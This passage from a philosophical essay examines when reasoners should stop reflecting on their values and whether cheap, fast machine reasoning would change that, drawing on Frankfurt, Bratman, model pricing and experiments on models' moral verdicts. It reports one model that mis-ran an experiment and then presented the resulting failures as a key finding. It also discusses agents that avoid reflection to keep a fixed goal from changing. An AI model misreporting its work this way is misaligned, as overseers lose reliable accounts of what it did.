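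Long reflection resembles parenthood in that a person may not be able to feel the force of an argument until she has worked through it, by which time it may have changed her. But reflection usually leaves reasons that she can write down. If Nadia changes her mind after a month, she can show her notes to a friend who still holds her old view, and the friend can look for mistakes. A mother can't share her experience in this way. So the later self is more accessible in reflection than in parenthood, at least when arguments caused the change. If the change came from something she can't write down, such as months of looking at the world differently, Paul's problem applies in full.

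### Who would use cheap thinking time

The ease of machine reasoning matters only to agents that expect to gain from reflecting. Suppose that settling the choice between A and B takes 10,000 steps of reasoning. If Nadia loses 0.001 with each step, her total loss is 10, which is more than the 4.8 she would gain, so she should act on her best guess. A machine with the same doubts that loses only 0.00001 per step would lose 0.1 in total, so it should continue. Reflection is a bad choice for Ruth even if she loses nothing with each step, so a machine like her would leave the question alone however easy its reasoning became.

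It might still do some thinking that could change its values, since the same thinking could also improve its plans. Suppose a long investigation would raise the value of Ruth's plan from 10 to 11 if she kept her values, and that she would get 0 if she lost them. She should go ahead if the chance of conversion is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If she were sure nothing could convert her, she could read every argument for B without risk. This fits Häggström's expectation that superintelligent agents would sometimes reflect on their final goals but rarely change them.

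An agent can also have a fixed goal that favors reflection. Bostrom allows for final goals about one's own goals, and a machine might have the final goal of holding values that survive careful criticism. It would then use plentiful thinking time much as Nadia would, and it might protect that one goal while revising all the others. Many people probably combine the two attitudes, treating their views on animals or taxes as a best guess while refusing to consider whether to betray their children.

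Premise 4, that machines may reflect well past the point where people stop, therefore depends on more than reflection taking them little time and effort. It is most plausible for machines that are uncertain about their values and think reflection is reliable, or that want their values to withstand criticism. A machine with a definite goal and a real chance of losing it might reflect on that goal less than people do, because it would see the danger more clearly.

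## How a chain of reflection can end without an arbitrary cut-off

Even someone with good reason to reflect, like Nadia, eventually has to stop reflecting and either stay or take the job. Two regresses seem to make any stopping point arbitrary. In the procedural regress, deciding how long to think about a question itself takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. This regress is about time and effort, and it arises even when someone is choosing a hotel room. In the evaluative regress, a person can judge any value by a further value, and that one by another. This regress would arise even for an agent that could think instantly.

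### Deciding how long to think

The economist John Conlisk states the procedural regress clearly and briefly in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). He writes P for an ordinary problem, such as how much to save for retirement, and F for the operation that expands a problem to include the effort of deliberating about it. F(P) is then the problem of how much effort to put into solving P, which is the trade-off behind the theorems on optimal stopping. But solving F(P) also takes effort, which leads to F(F(P)), and so on. Conlisk asks why someone who can't find the best answer to P should be able to find the best answer to F(P), which will often be a more complicated problem.

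Conlisk advises economists to model P and F(P) and ignore the rest, and he suspects that something other than optimization, such as learning or habit, has to end the regress. This is sensible advice for building models, but it doesn't explain why a person would be rational to stop there. In his example, an agent that can deliberate at no cost is motivated to do so forever. This does no harm in the example because he assumes that more deliberation brings the agent closer to a perfect decision, but nobody can assume that about reflection on values.

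The regress also raises the question of whether it is consistent to assume that people choose imperfectly because thinking takes effort, yet choose the best way of thinking. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, showed that it is. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the number, so she has all the information she needs, but she doesn't know what it implies. She could guess, or she could test the number on a computer. If she doubts that her computer can do it, she could buy a book of algorithms, but she may not know how useful the book would be. Each option for resolving an uncertainty brings a new uncertainty, which in turn brings more options.

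Lipman proves that there is a complete set of options, meaning that another round of this process would add nothing to it. In general, reaching it requires a transfinite sequence, which continues past every finite level. But the economist, not the agent, constructs this sequence. The agent only picks whichever option looks best to her, and her view of the options may be badly mistaken. So the proof removes the contradiction but gives no rule for when to stop. It would apply equally to a machine, because it doesn't depend on fatigue or a small memory.

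The philosopher Hanti Lin proposes that an agent can justifiably stop deliberating once thinking further about how to decide is no longer clearly better than taking one of the available acts. The agent doesn't have to prove that stopping is best, which would take more thought. A machine could use the same standard but might stop much later, because another round of thinking uses so little of its time and resources.

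Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, treats how to act, how to deliberate about it and how to monitor that deliberation as separate problems, each with its own best answer, so an agent doesn't have to solve them all together. An agent faces a problem only if it has options at that level. On many views, people face only the first few levels, because they can't respond to considerations any higher up, or can do so only automatically. At some levels the best option may be to do nothing. Twelfth-order deliberation, Thorstad's example, would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth starting. On an increasingly popular view, people monitor their thinking largely through the feelings it produces, which don't require another round of argument.

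An endless series of levels of deliberation wouldn't necessarily take forever. Suppose someone thinks for an hour, after spending six minutes deciding whether to do so and 36 seconds deciding whether to spend the six minutes, with each further level taking a tenth as long as the one below. The whole series takes less than 67 minutes. But Thorstad expects the higher-level problems to become rapidly harder, while the benefits of solving them soon shrink. If so, any agent whose thinking uses time or other resources should stop after a few levels. The claim that people lack the capacity for higher levels depends on human limits, so a machine might be able to reason at more levels.

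Separating the levels also helps with the problem Thorstad calls rational irrationality, where sensible deliberation sometimes leads to a foolish act. He describes a mother who is busy at work and preoccupied with paying for food, electricity and her children's education. She takes a loan without thinking enough about repaying it, and her family is evicted. Simon would have called her choice procedurally rational if it came from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad considers the borrowing irrational, even though she divided her attention rationally.

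The same distinction applies to values. A woman may be right to stop thinking about whether to eat meat while her child is ill, and still hold a view she would have rejected after another week of thought. So Premise 2 of the argument, that when people stop reflecting affects their values, can be true even if everyone stops at a sensible time.

### Judging values by further values

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want that desire not to control what he does. Frankfurt said that such an addict identifies with the desire to abstain, which makes it more truly his own than the craving. But the addict could ask whether he wants to have this higher-order desire, then ask the same about that further desire, and so on. Frankfurt wrote that nothing prevents an endless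 series of such desires except "common sense and, perhaps, a saving fatigue". He added that a decisive commitment to one desire can end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that higher-order desires are still just desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires, and a person might not care which of them wins. A decisive commitment is arbitrary if it just means refusing to consider desires of a higher order.

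In Watson's own account, which has no hierarchy of desires, people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they want to act on. Their values are the ends and principles they would defend, in a calm and honest moment, as part of a good life. A person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others she still holds. For example, a woman might question her loyalty to her family because she cares about fairness, and later revise her idea of fairness because of what it would require her to do to her family. A person can't reject all her values at once, because she would have nothing left to judge them by.

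This argument doesn't depend on human limits. If it is right, a machine with a single final goal could not reject that goal by reflecting on it, though it might lose the goal in another way. A machine with several values could use each to criticize the others. But Watson's point doesn't establish when the machine should stop, since it could keep using its values to criticize one another.

### Checking a sum

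*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) summarizes a later essay in which Frankfurt answered Watson. Someone who has added up a column of figures can always check the total again, but stopping isn't arbitrary if her results agree and she doesn't expect another check to change the total. In the same way, a person can stop evaluating her desires when she finds no conflict among them and expects none.

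The analogy is helpful, but it assumes that the checks are good. If she misread a 7 on the receipt as a 1 when making her list, she can add up the list fifty times and get the same wrong total. Repeatedly reconsidering a moral question from the same upbringing and the same few examples may likewise preserve the same mistake.

In the lecture notes *Identification*, Holton (2009) observes that the person in Frankfurt's example decides that no more checking is warranted, and that she might do so while thinking she could later have reason to revise her answer. This turns the evaluative regress back into a procedural one, because she is judging whether more thought is worthwhile. That judgement is easy when she is checking a sum, because her view of how much accuracy matters doesn't depend on the total. But when she is checking her values, she has to rely on those same values to make it. Rawls's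 rule for choosing a plan of life has the same difficulty.

Holton also doubts that deciding between conflicting desires is much like checking a sum. A person could decide in favor of A over B, B over C, and C over A. If she permanently gives up whichever desire loses, the order of the comparisons determines which one is left:

| First comparison | Desire she gives up first | Desire left at the end |
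| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | B | C |
| B and C | C | A |
| C and A | A | B |

In each case she ends up with no conflict, but a different order would have left her with a different desire and still no conflict.

The philosopher Adrian Piper objects to the appeal to decisiveness. In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she argues that a person can't simply decide that no questions remain. If her values are still suspect, she still has questions to answer, however firmly she has committed herself. If she stops because she lacks the stamina for more self-evaluation, the desire she stops at has no special authority. Frankfurt replied to a related worry by arguing that a person can be wholehearted in a commitment even though her expectations might turn out wrong, because the risk may be worth taking. Piper answers that the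 commitment is unjustified if she hasn't taken the risk into account. I think Piper is right, but a person who has considered the risk can still reasonably accept it.

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt shifted from decisions to satisfaction, which he defined as "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition" in a person's whole mental system. A satisfied person has no interest in changing her desires, and she doesn't need a further desire to approve of them. This ends the regress, because a lack of interest in change is not another desire that needs approval.

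Peeters thinks this standard is too weak and conflicts with Frankfurt's own view that persons actively help shape what moves them. He finds the earlier standard too strong, and cites the philosopher David Velleman, who compared identification to repression in one of Freud's patients, a man who acknowledged his love for his father and disowned his hatred. Velleman thought that disowning the hatred was what made the man ill. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, while a person can reject a desire and remain fully aware of it. This answers the comparison with repression, but a person who disowns a desire may still wrongly conclude that the conflict is resolved once the desire stops troubling them.

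Some of these critics may be asking Frankfurt for something he wasn't trying to provide. According to *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, critics have tended to complain that his account lacks normative foundations, and have often missed that he wanted to explain how people avoid being passive about what they care about. An account of what makes a value someone's own can succeed without showing that the value is good or would survive more thought. But to predict what longer reflection would do, we need to know whether the value would survive it.

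### A tired person and a tireless reasoner

Imagine that a woman has worried all evening about eating meat. By eleven o'clock she has stopped thinking about it and feels no conflict. Under the rule for checking sums, she isn't entitled to stop for good if she expects the doubt to return when she is rested. If she never considers whether it would return, it's unclear whether the rule allows her to stop.

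Satisfaction seems to come more easily to her, since she has no wish to change anything. Frankfurt added that this lack of interest must come from a person's understanding of her own condition, which would exclude someone who had merely stopped paying attention. But he also set a low bar for accepting one's own desires. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), he wrote that identifying with them is largely "the default condition" and that people may accept them "in weary resignation". On that view the woman's taste for meat is still her own, but this doesn't show that her doubt has been answered.

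Whether the absence of conflict is a finding or a side effect of a limited search depends on how likely the search was to uncover a conflict. Let h be the chance, before she reflects, that her values contain a conflict she hasn't noticed, and let d be the chance that her reflection would reveal it. If she finds nothing, and assuming that she never imagines a conflict that isn't there, the chance that one exists is

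h(1 − d) ÷ (1 − hd).

Suppose h is 50 percent. If careful reflection would reveal a conflict nine times out of ten, finding none lowers the chance that one exists to about 9 percent. If she is so tired that she would notice only one conflict in ten, finding none is very weak evidence and lowers the chance only to about 47 percent.

People probably miss many conflicts even when rested, as the experiment on morally equivalent cases suggests, so an ordinary feeling that one's values fit together is weak evidence that they do.

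A tireless reasoner has the opposite problem. Suppose a machine concludes that animal suffering matters a great deal. It then wonders whether it learned this from sentimental stories, whether its suspicion of sentiment is just an intellectual fashion, and whether it is wrong to distrust fashions. If it can always produce another doubt and treats each one as a conflict, it can never stop under Frankfurt's rule. But if it would produce a doubt whether or not its values contained a real conflict, then having the doubt doesn't change the probability of a conflict, which would stay at 50 percent in the example.

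The machine therefore needs a way to tell which doubts matter. Someone checking a restaurant bill could wonder whether a demon is tampering with her memory, but this gives her no reason to prefer another total. Similarly, the thought that training might have produced any of a machine's values doesn't favor one of them over another, though it might be a reason for less confidence in all of them. A doubt favors a change only if it counts against a particular value more than against the alternatives, and this test doesn't depend on human limits. For example, evidence that fish don't feel pain would count against worrying about fishing.

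A very large number of doubts may still remain. If 200 such doubts have failed to change the machine's verdict, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rough estimate, gives the next one a 1 in 202 chance of changing it. At some point the expected improvement becomes too small to justify even thinking that takes very little compute. The estimate assumes that the next doubt will resemble the earlier ones, so it is misleading if the machine's training has left it unable to think of the important objection. The estimate could also fail on a question where the balance of reasons keeps returning to a tie.

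An agent that is unsure which moral view is right may also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, then how to choose among the methods for doing so, and so on up a hierarchy. Trammell (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, this hierarchy converges on a definite measure of how worthwhile each act is, for any finite set of acts. The agent then doesn't need fatigue to end the regress. One condition is that the measure captures how much better one act is than another, not just their ranking, which some moral views may not allow. Even when the conditions hold, convergence gives the agent a way to act under uncertainty without establishing which moral view is true.

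### Leaving a question closed

People can also stop reflecting without believing that they have answered the question. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that an intention normally settles what a person will do, and that the person tends not to reconsider it. If Nadia decides to go abroad, she can give up her flat, book a flight and tell the clinic when she will arrive. She couldn't do much of this if she reopened the question every morning. For Bratman, whether it is reasonable to leave the question closed depends largely on whether her general habits of reconsidering decisions serve her well.

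Part of this argument depends on human limits, because people have little time to deliberate and need to save it for new problems. But plans also let agents coordinate with one another and with their own future actions. The clinic needs to know whether Nadia is coming, no matter how quickly she thinks. A machine that works with others, or on projects with many steps, would have the same reason to keep to a plan.

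Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) gives another reason not to reopen a decision, which is that later judgement may be worse. People form resolutions partly to withstand temptations that they expect to distort their thinking, so it can be rational not to reconsider when the temptation arrives. Someone who has resolved to stop smoking shouldn't reopen the question at a party with a cigarette in front of her. The same applies to any reasoner whose judgement is sometimes worse than it was when it made the decision. A machine might not get tired or crave nicotine, but it would have the same reason for caution if a skilled manipulator were choosing the arguments it saw.

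Valerie Tiberius argues in *The Reflective Life* (2008) that living well requires limits on reflection. A wise person sometimes examines her commitments, but she also has to be able to stop and become absorbed in them. Someone who spends dinner with a friend assessing whether friendship is worthwhile misses much of what makes it worthwhile. This gives people a reason to reflect less than they could, even when they aren't tired, because they can't easily reflect and be absorbed at the same time, and they have commitments that lose value under constant scrutiny. The reason would be weaker for an agent that could reflect without interrupting what it was doing, and it might not apply to one that got nothing out of absorption.

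These are reasons to set a question aside for a while, and they don't rule out returning to it later. Nadia might sign a one-year contract and plan to reconsider when it ends. By then she may be tired, busy or attached to her new patients, and never do so. A machine could stick to its plan for the same year and then use its notes to resume where it had stopped.

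## What longer and faster reasoning means for a machine

A machine's reflection costs money, whether the machine thinks without a break or resumes from its notes a year later. Premise 3 of the argument is that a step of thought costs much less for a machine than for a person. Current prices support this, but for one of the best models the difference is closer to a factor of 100 than to the 10,000 in the worked example on stopping.

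### Four quantities

A claim that a machine can think "more" than a person could refer to any of four quantities:

- length: how many tokens there are in one chain of reasoning, where each step can build on earlier ones
- speed: how many tokens the machine produces per second
- parallelism: how many chains it runs at the same time
- retention: how much of its earlier reasoning it can still use

If a thousand people each think about eating meat for one minute, they do almost 17 hours of thinking between them, but nobody reaches an idea that takes an hour of thought. A thousand short chains of machine reasoning have the same limitation. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports an estimate that up to nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. This estimate counts agents working in parallel, and two billion of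 them answering customers' emails wouldn't add up to one long reflection.

How much a model retains depends partly on its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. Google already offered a window of a million tokens in 2024. When a chain of reasoning exceeds the window, the software has to drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary.

Even within the window, the software determines what the model sees. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a model must work out how unfamiliar environments behave by acting in them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one step to the next, according to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents. OpenAI compared this score with the scores of older models tested under less favorable conditions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from preserving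 the reasoning.

### The price of a million tokens

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which leads a widely used index of model intelligence, costs $8 per million tokens of input (the text it reads) and $40 per million tokens of output (the text it writes, including its reasoning). A million tokens is about 700,000 words, or seven or eight ordinary books. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the tests behind the index.

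If the whole $26.54 went on output, it would pay for about 660,000 tokens, so the model averaged at most about 245 tokens per second over the 45 minutes. At that pace, a million tokens would take 68 minutes. Anthropic also sells a mode that is 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

For comparison, adults typically read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute. The fast typist's speed of 120 words a minute is a rough estimate of how fast people think in words. The table uses $30 an hour as the value of a person's time.

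| | Time for 700,000 words | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.2 writing | 68 minutes | $40 |
| Fable 5.2 writing, fast mode | 27 minutes | $80 |
| Person reading | 49 hours | about $1,500 |
| Person thinking in words | 97 hours | about $2,900 |

An hour of Fable 5.2 costs about $35, close to the cost of an hour of a person's time in a rich country. The machine is cheaper per word only because it produces about 85 times as many words per hour. Premise 3 still holds, because it is about steps of thought rather than hours. But the price per word is only about 70 times lower, so the ceiling on worthwhile thinking, which is inversely proportional to c, would be about 70 times higher.

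This comparison assumes that a word of machine reasoning accomplishes as much as a word of human thought. The assumption could be wrong in either direction, since models repeat themselves and people sometimes think without words.

It also leaves out retention, which can cost more than the reasoning itself. Suppose the model writes its million tokens in 32 stretches of 31,250 and rereads everything so far at the start of each new stretch. By the end it has reread

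31,250 × (1 + 2 + … + 31) = 15.5 million tokens,

which costs $124 at the standard input price and brings the total to $164. (Developers usually charge less for text a model has recently read, so the real bill would probably be lower.) If the model instead wrote itself a 5,000-token summary after each stretch and read only that, writing and reading the summaries would add about $7. But a summary might record that the model rejected an argument about fish without recording why. If the reason was a mistake, the later stretches would have little chance of discovering it.

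Fortune (2026) reports that the effective price businesses pay OpenAI fell 38 percent in the weeks after August 1, and the price they pay Anthropic fell 22 percent. Stewart describes research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. The strongest models offset some of this saving by writing more. Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens on the index's tests, almost four times the median for competing systems. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that the model's price is already too high to justify for many tasks.

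A person who reflects for 97 hours gives up those hours herself, and most people can't spare them. When a machine reasons at length, its developer or customer gives up money or computing time that could have gone to something else. Forty dollars is trivial for a company that wants to know what its model would conclude about its own values, but it is a lot to add to every request for help with a spreadsheet.

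### What speed can't hurry

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. He imagined a simulated human brain that ran 10,000 times as fast as a biological one and could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He distinguished this from a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects working together, and from a quality superintelligence, which thinks better rather than just faster. Current models write much faster than people can think, but they don't meet his definition because they still can't do a good deal of what people can.

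The rest of the world would seem very slow to such a mind. If it ran 10,000 times faster than a human brain and waited a day for a friend's advice, it would have 27 years to think. At 85 times human speed, it would have 12 weeks.

The benefit of speed depends on how much of the reflection consists of thinking. Suppose a woman spends 97 hours thinking about meat and then goes without it for 30 days to see what that is like. The whole process would take 817 hours. Thinking 85 times faster would reduce it to about 721, a saving of 12 percent. The same limit applies to experiments. If her view depends on whether fish feel pain, and biologists need three years to find out, faster reasoning won't get the result sooner, though it might help the biologists design a better study.

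A machine could skip the 30 days and read what thousands of people have written about giving up meat. That is probably enough to learn whether people miss eating it. Reading is less useful for the kind of experience L. A. Paul discusses, such as parenthood. Speed therefore helps most when the relevant facts and arguments are already written down but nobody has taken the time to put them together. This might be true of a great deal of moral philosophy, though nobody knows how much.

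### Training models to stop

Developers also train models to keep their reasoning short. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training reward for three small models. They used questions with known answers, from school science, arithmetic, common sense and logic, and trained the models in rounds:

1. The model writes four chains of reasoning for each question.
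2. The training program discards any chain that leads to a wrong answer.
3. It scores each remaining chain by how much more likely the chain makes the correct answer, minus a penalty for length.
4. The model trains on the best chain for each question, and the next round starts with the improved model.

If p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer without reasoning, q is the probability after reasoning, and n is the number of tokens in the chain, the score is

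ln q − ln p − 0.1 × ln n.

Suppose p is 0.2. A chain of 100 tokens that raises the probability to 0.8 scores 1.39 − 0.46 = 0.93. A chain of 400 tokens that raises it to 0.85 scores 1.45 − 0.60 = 0.85. The shorter chain scores higher, so the model learns to leave out the extra 300 tokens. De Sabbata and colleagues compared this method with an earlier one that selects chains only for reaching the correct answer. Their models wrote 20 to 27 percent fewer tokens and were about as accurate. Microsoft's Phi-2, for example, used 123 tokens per question instead of 157.

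After this training, a model stops reasoning out of habit, without calculating whether another thought is worthwhile. It learned the habit from questions whose answers the researchers already knew. If the habit carries over to moral questions, the model will stop thinking about what to value at the point where stopping worked in school science and arithmetic, which would be an odd way to decide when to stop.

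Other developers soon used similar penalties on much longer chains. In January 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot described training its model Kimi k1.5 by comparing several answers to the same problem and rewarding short correct answers more than long ones. Later that year, Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck trained a model called L1 to answer correctly while keeping to a length the user states in the request. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, compared with 75 for its predecessor, and scores higher (72.6 percent against 65.7). Customers like such improvements, which gives developers a reason to remove reasoning that doesn't help with the task.

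Most tasks also end, and the model's reasoning stops when they do. A person who puts a doubt aside may find it coming back later, but a model that has delivered its answer does nothing more until a person or a program sends it another request. If the software hasn't saved its reasoning, the model will then have to start again. So a machine's work can be interrupted and resumed, much as a person's can, even though machines don't get tired.

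### Long reasoning in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of long machine reasoning reaching conclusions that people hadn't reached. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all of the function's zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Before the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of those zeros.

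Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the problem. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they raised the proportion to 67.2 percent.

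The two sessions produced 31 million tokens. At the typist's speed, that is about 3,000 hours of thinking in words, or a year and a half of full-time work. At Fable 5.2's price, the tokens would cost about $1,240. Most of this effort was unsuccessful. Thirty of the subagents tried and failed to develop new ideas, while two came up with the key ones and thirteen checked the arguments.

The case also bears on premise 4, that machines may reflect long after people stop. After the first 650 ideas, Claude needed a person to tell it to continue. Sumner's later messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude was skeptical at first, and Anthropic thinks this may be because its training had taught it that open problems are hard and AI models are limited. A model might give up early on moral questions for the same reason, but in this case a few words of encouragement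 were enough to keep Claude going.

In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis itself. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers, which confirmed that every step was valid. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the written version is more than 250,000 pages long. Reading it at two minutes a page would take about four years of full-time work.

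People may have been closer to a proof than this suggests. Williams adds that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who were still working through it in late November. If the draft is correct, a person reached the same conclusion at about the same time by a far shorter route.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of many recent results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI systems do not seem to be mainly good at searching for counterexamples, which takes patience more than insight.

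Some of these results took surprisingly little reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in October, almost all from a single agent given a single prompt. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost between $100 and $1,000. That token count is comparable to the few million words of moral reflection that a devoted philosopher might manage in a career. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on only about 9 percent of them.

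### Why values have no proof checker

Models do much worse at work that nobody can check mechanically. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the jobs of Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's capabilities index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

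*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that, in an earlier round of tests, the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that require judgment. When GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. More reasoning along the same lines would have made the report more elaborate without correcting the mistake.

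A model that can check its answers, whether with a proof checker or by experiment, may still fail to find a good one. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The agents could run experiments to test their ideas, and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best achieved only 15 percent of that technique's improvement.

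Lean can check a proof because mathematicians give it an exact statement to prove, and because they largely agree on the starting assumptions and on which steps are allowed. Questions of value usually lack the exact statement and the agreed assumptions. Consider this argument:

1. It is wrong to cause serious suffering for the sake of a minor pleasure.
2. Buying factory-farmed meat causes serious suffering for the sake of a minor pleasure.
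3. So buying factory-farmed meat is wrong.

A computer could confirm that the third line follows from the first two, but not that the first is true. Someone who is certain that buying meat is fine can accept the logic and reject one of the premises. Mathematicians hardly ever respond to a surprising theorem by giving up an axiom, though in principle they could. In ethics, rejecting a premise is normal and often sensible, because people may be more confident about a particular case than about any general principle.

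Stating the question exactly is also harder. Even in mathematics, as Leech and colleagues point out, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. For a value such as fairness, this would be most of the work, because specifying whether fairness concerns people's incomes or their chances in life, and how to measure it, already settles most of what people disagree about.

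Some parts of moral reflection can be checked. A machine can look up whether a claim about farming is accurate and compare its verdicts on similar cases for consistency. It could do far more of both than a person has time for. But two agents can each have accurate beliefs and consistent verdicts and still want different things.

Moral reasoning has no equivalent of a proof checker, which affects how much a machine gains from reasoning for longer or running more chains of reasoning. Suppose each step of an argument has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, every step is necessary, and nothing catches the errors. An argument of 1,000 steps then has a 37 percent chance of containing no errors, and one of 10,000 steps has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. A proof checker catches each mistake so that the model can try again, which keeps very long arguments reliable. Most moral arguments are less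 fragile than this, since they tend to rest on several independent considerations. But a conclusion that a machine needs a million words to reach is more likely to depend on a long sequence of steps than one it can reach in a thousand.

For parallel chains, suppose each has a 1 percent chance of finding the right answer. Among 500 independent chains, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3 percent.

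A proof checker will pick out the successful chains of reasoning. Without one, the machine has 500 answers, about five of them right, and no way to identify them. It could take the most common answer, but if people rarely reach the best answer, a model trained on human writing might rarely reach it too.

Having a model judge the answers instead is risky at present, because the models in Hong's tests preferred their own output to better work by people. A judge with the same training as the reasoner may also accept the same bad arguments.

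## Experiments on reasoning length and models' moral verdicts

No proof checker can score a moral verdict, so researchers studying how reasoning affects verdicts usually give a model the same dilemma with reasoning switched off and then on, and count how often its answer changes. On familiar dilemmas, the answer rarely changes. But the experiments cover very short stretches of reasoning, so they provide little evidence about what a million words would do.

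### Instant and thinking modes

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios, ranging from trolley problems to gene editing and predictive policing. Each model answered every scenario three times with thinking mode and three times without it. Each time, it gave a yes-or-no verdict and picked the ethical framework behind its answer from six options, such as utilitarian or deontological. Madur then compared each model's majority answers in the two modes.

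| Model | Average reasoning (tokens) | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

In all five models the framework changed more often than the verdict, and Madur concludes that reasoning more often relabels the rationale than changes the answer. This is probably right, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the models chose among six frameworks and only two verdicts. Their answers also varied within a single mode, where a model's three answers disagreed about the framework on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and about the verdict on 0 to 7. Taking the majority answer removes only some of this noise. A second batch of instant answers would show how much change to expect without any extra reasoning.

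Reasoning hardly affected how much the models agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode. In instant mode, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. In the footbridge case, one of the other 21, only Gemini approved of pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people.

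On those 21 scenarios, reasoning raised average agreement from 5.4 to 6.7 of the 10 possible pairs of models, about as much as if seven lone dissenters had joined the majority. Agreement rose on 10 scenarios, fell on 4 and stayed the same on 7. The p-value is 0.026, but Madur made about 20 comparisons and says the result would not be significant after correcting for them. Madur also chose these scenarios because the models disagreed on them in instant mode, so any dissent that was a one-off slip would tend to disappear when the models were asked again. Four of the 79 unanimous scenarios gained a dissenter. Over the whole set, the share of agreeing pairs rose by only about one percentage point.

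Madur also varied details such as a person's race, age or occupation in ten of the cases. With reasoning, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on one case instead of three, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen each did so on one instead of two. This resembles the finding that people become somewhat more consistent when they reconsider similar cases. But the differences are only one or two cases per model, and some of the inconsistency was reasonable. In instant mode, for example, DeepSeek excused an unemployed parent who stole food for hungry children but not a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay, and most people would see a moral difference between the two.

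### How little the models reasoned

At 700 words per thousand tokens, Claude's 33 tokens are about 23 words, which a person thinking at the fast typist's speed would get through in 12 seconds. Qwen's 2,639 tokens would take the same person about a quarter of an hour. In the whole experiment, five models each reasoned about 100 scenarios three times, using about 1.3 million tokens in total. A single long reflection of the kind described in premise 4 would use about as many.

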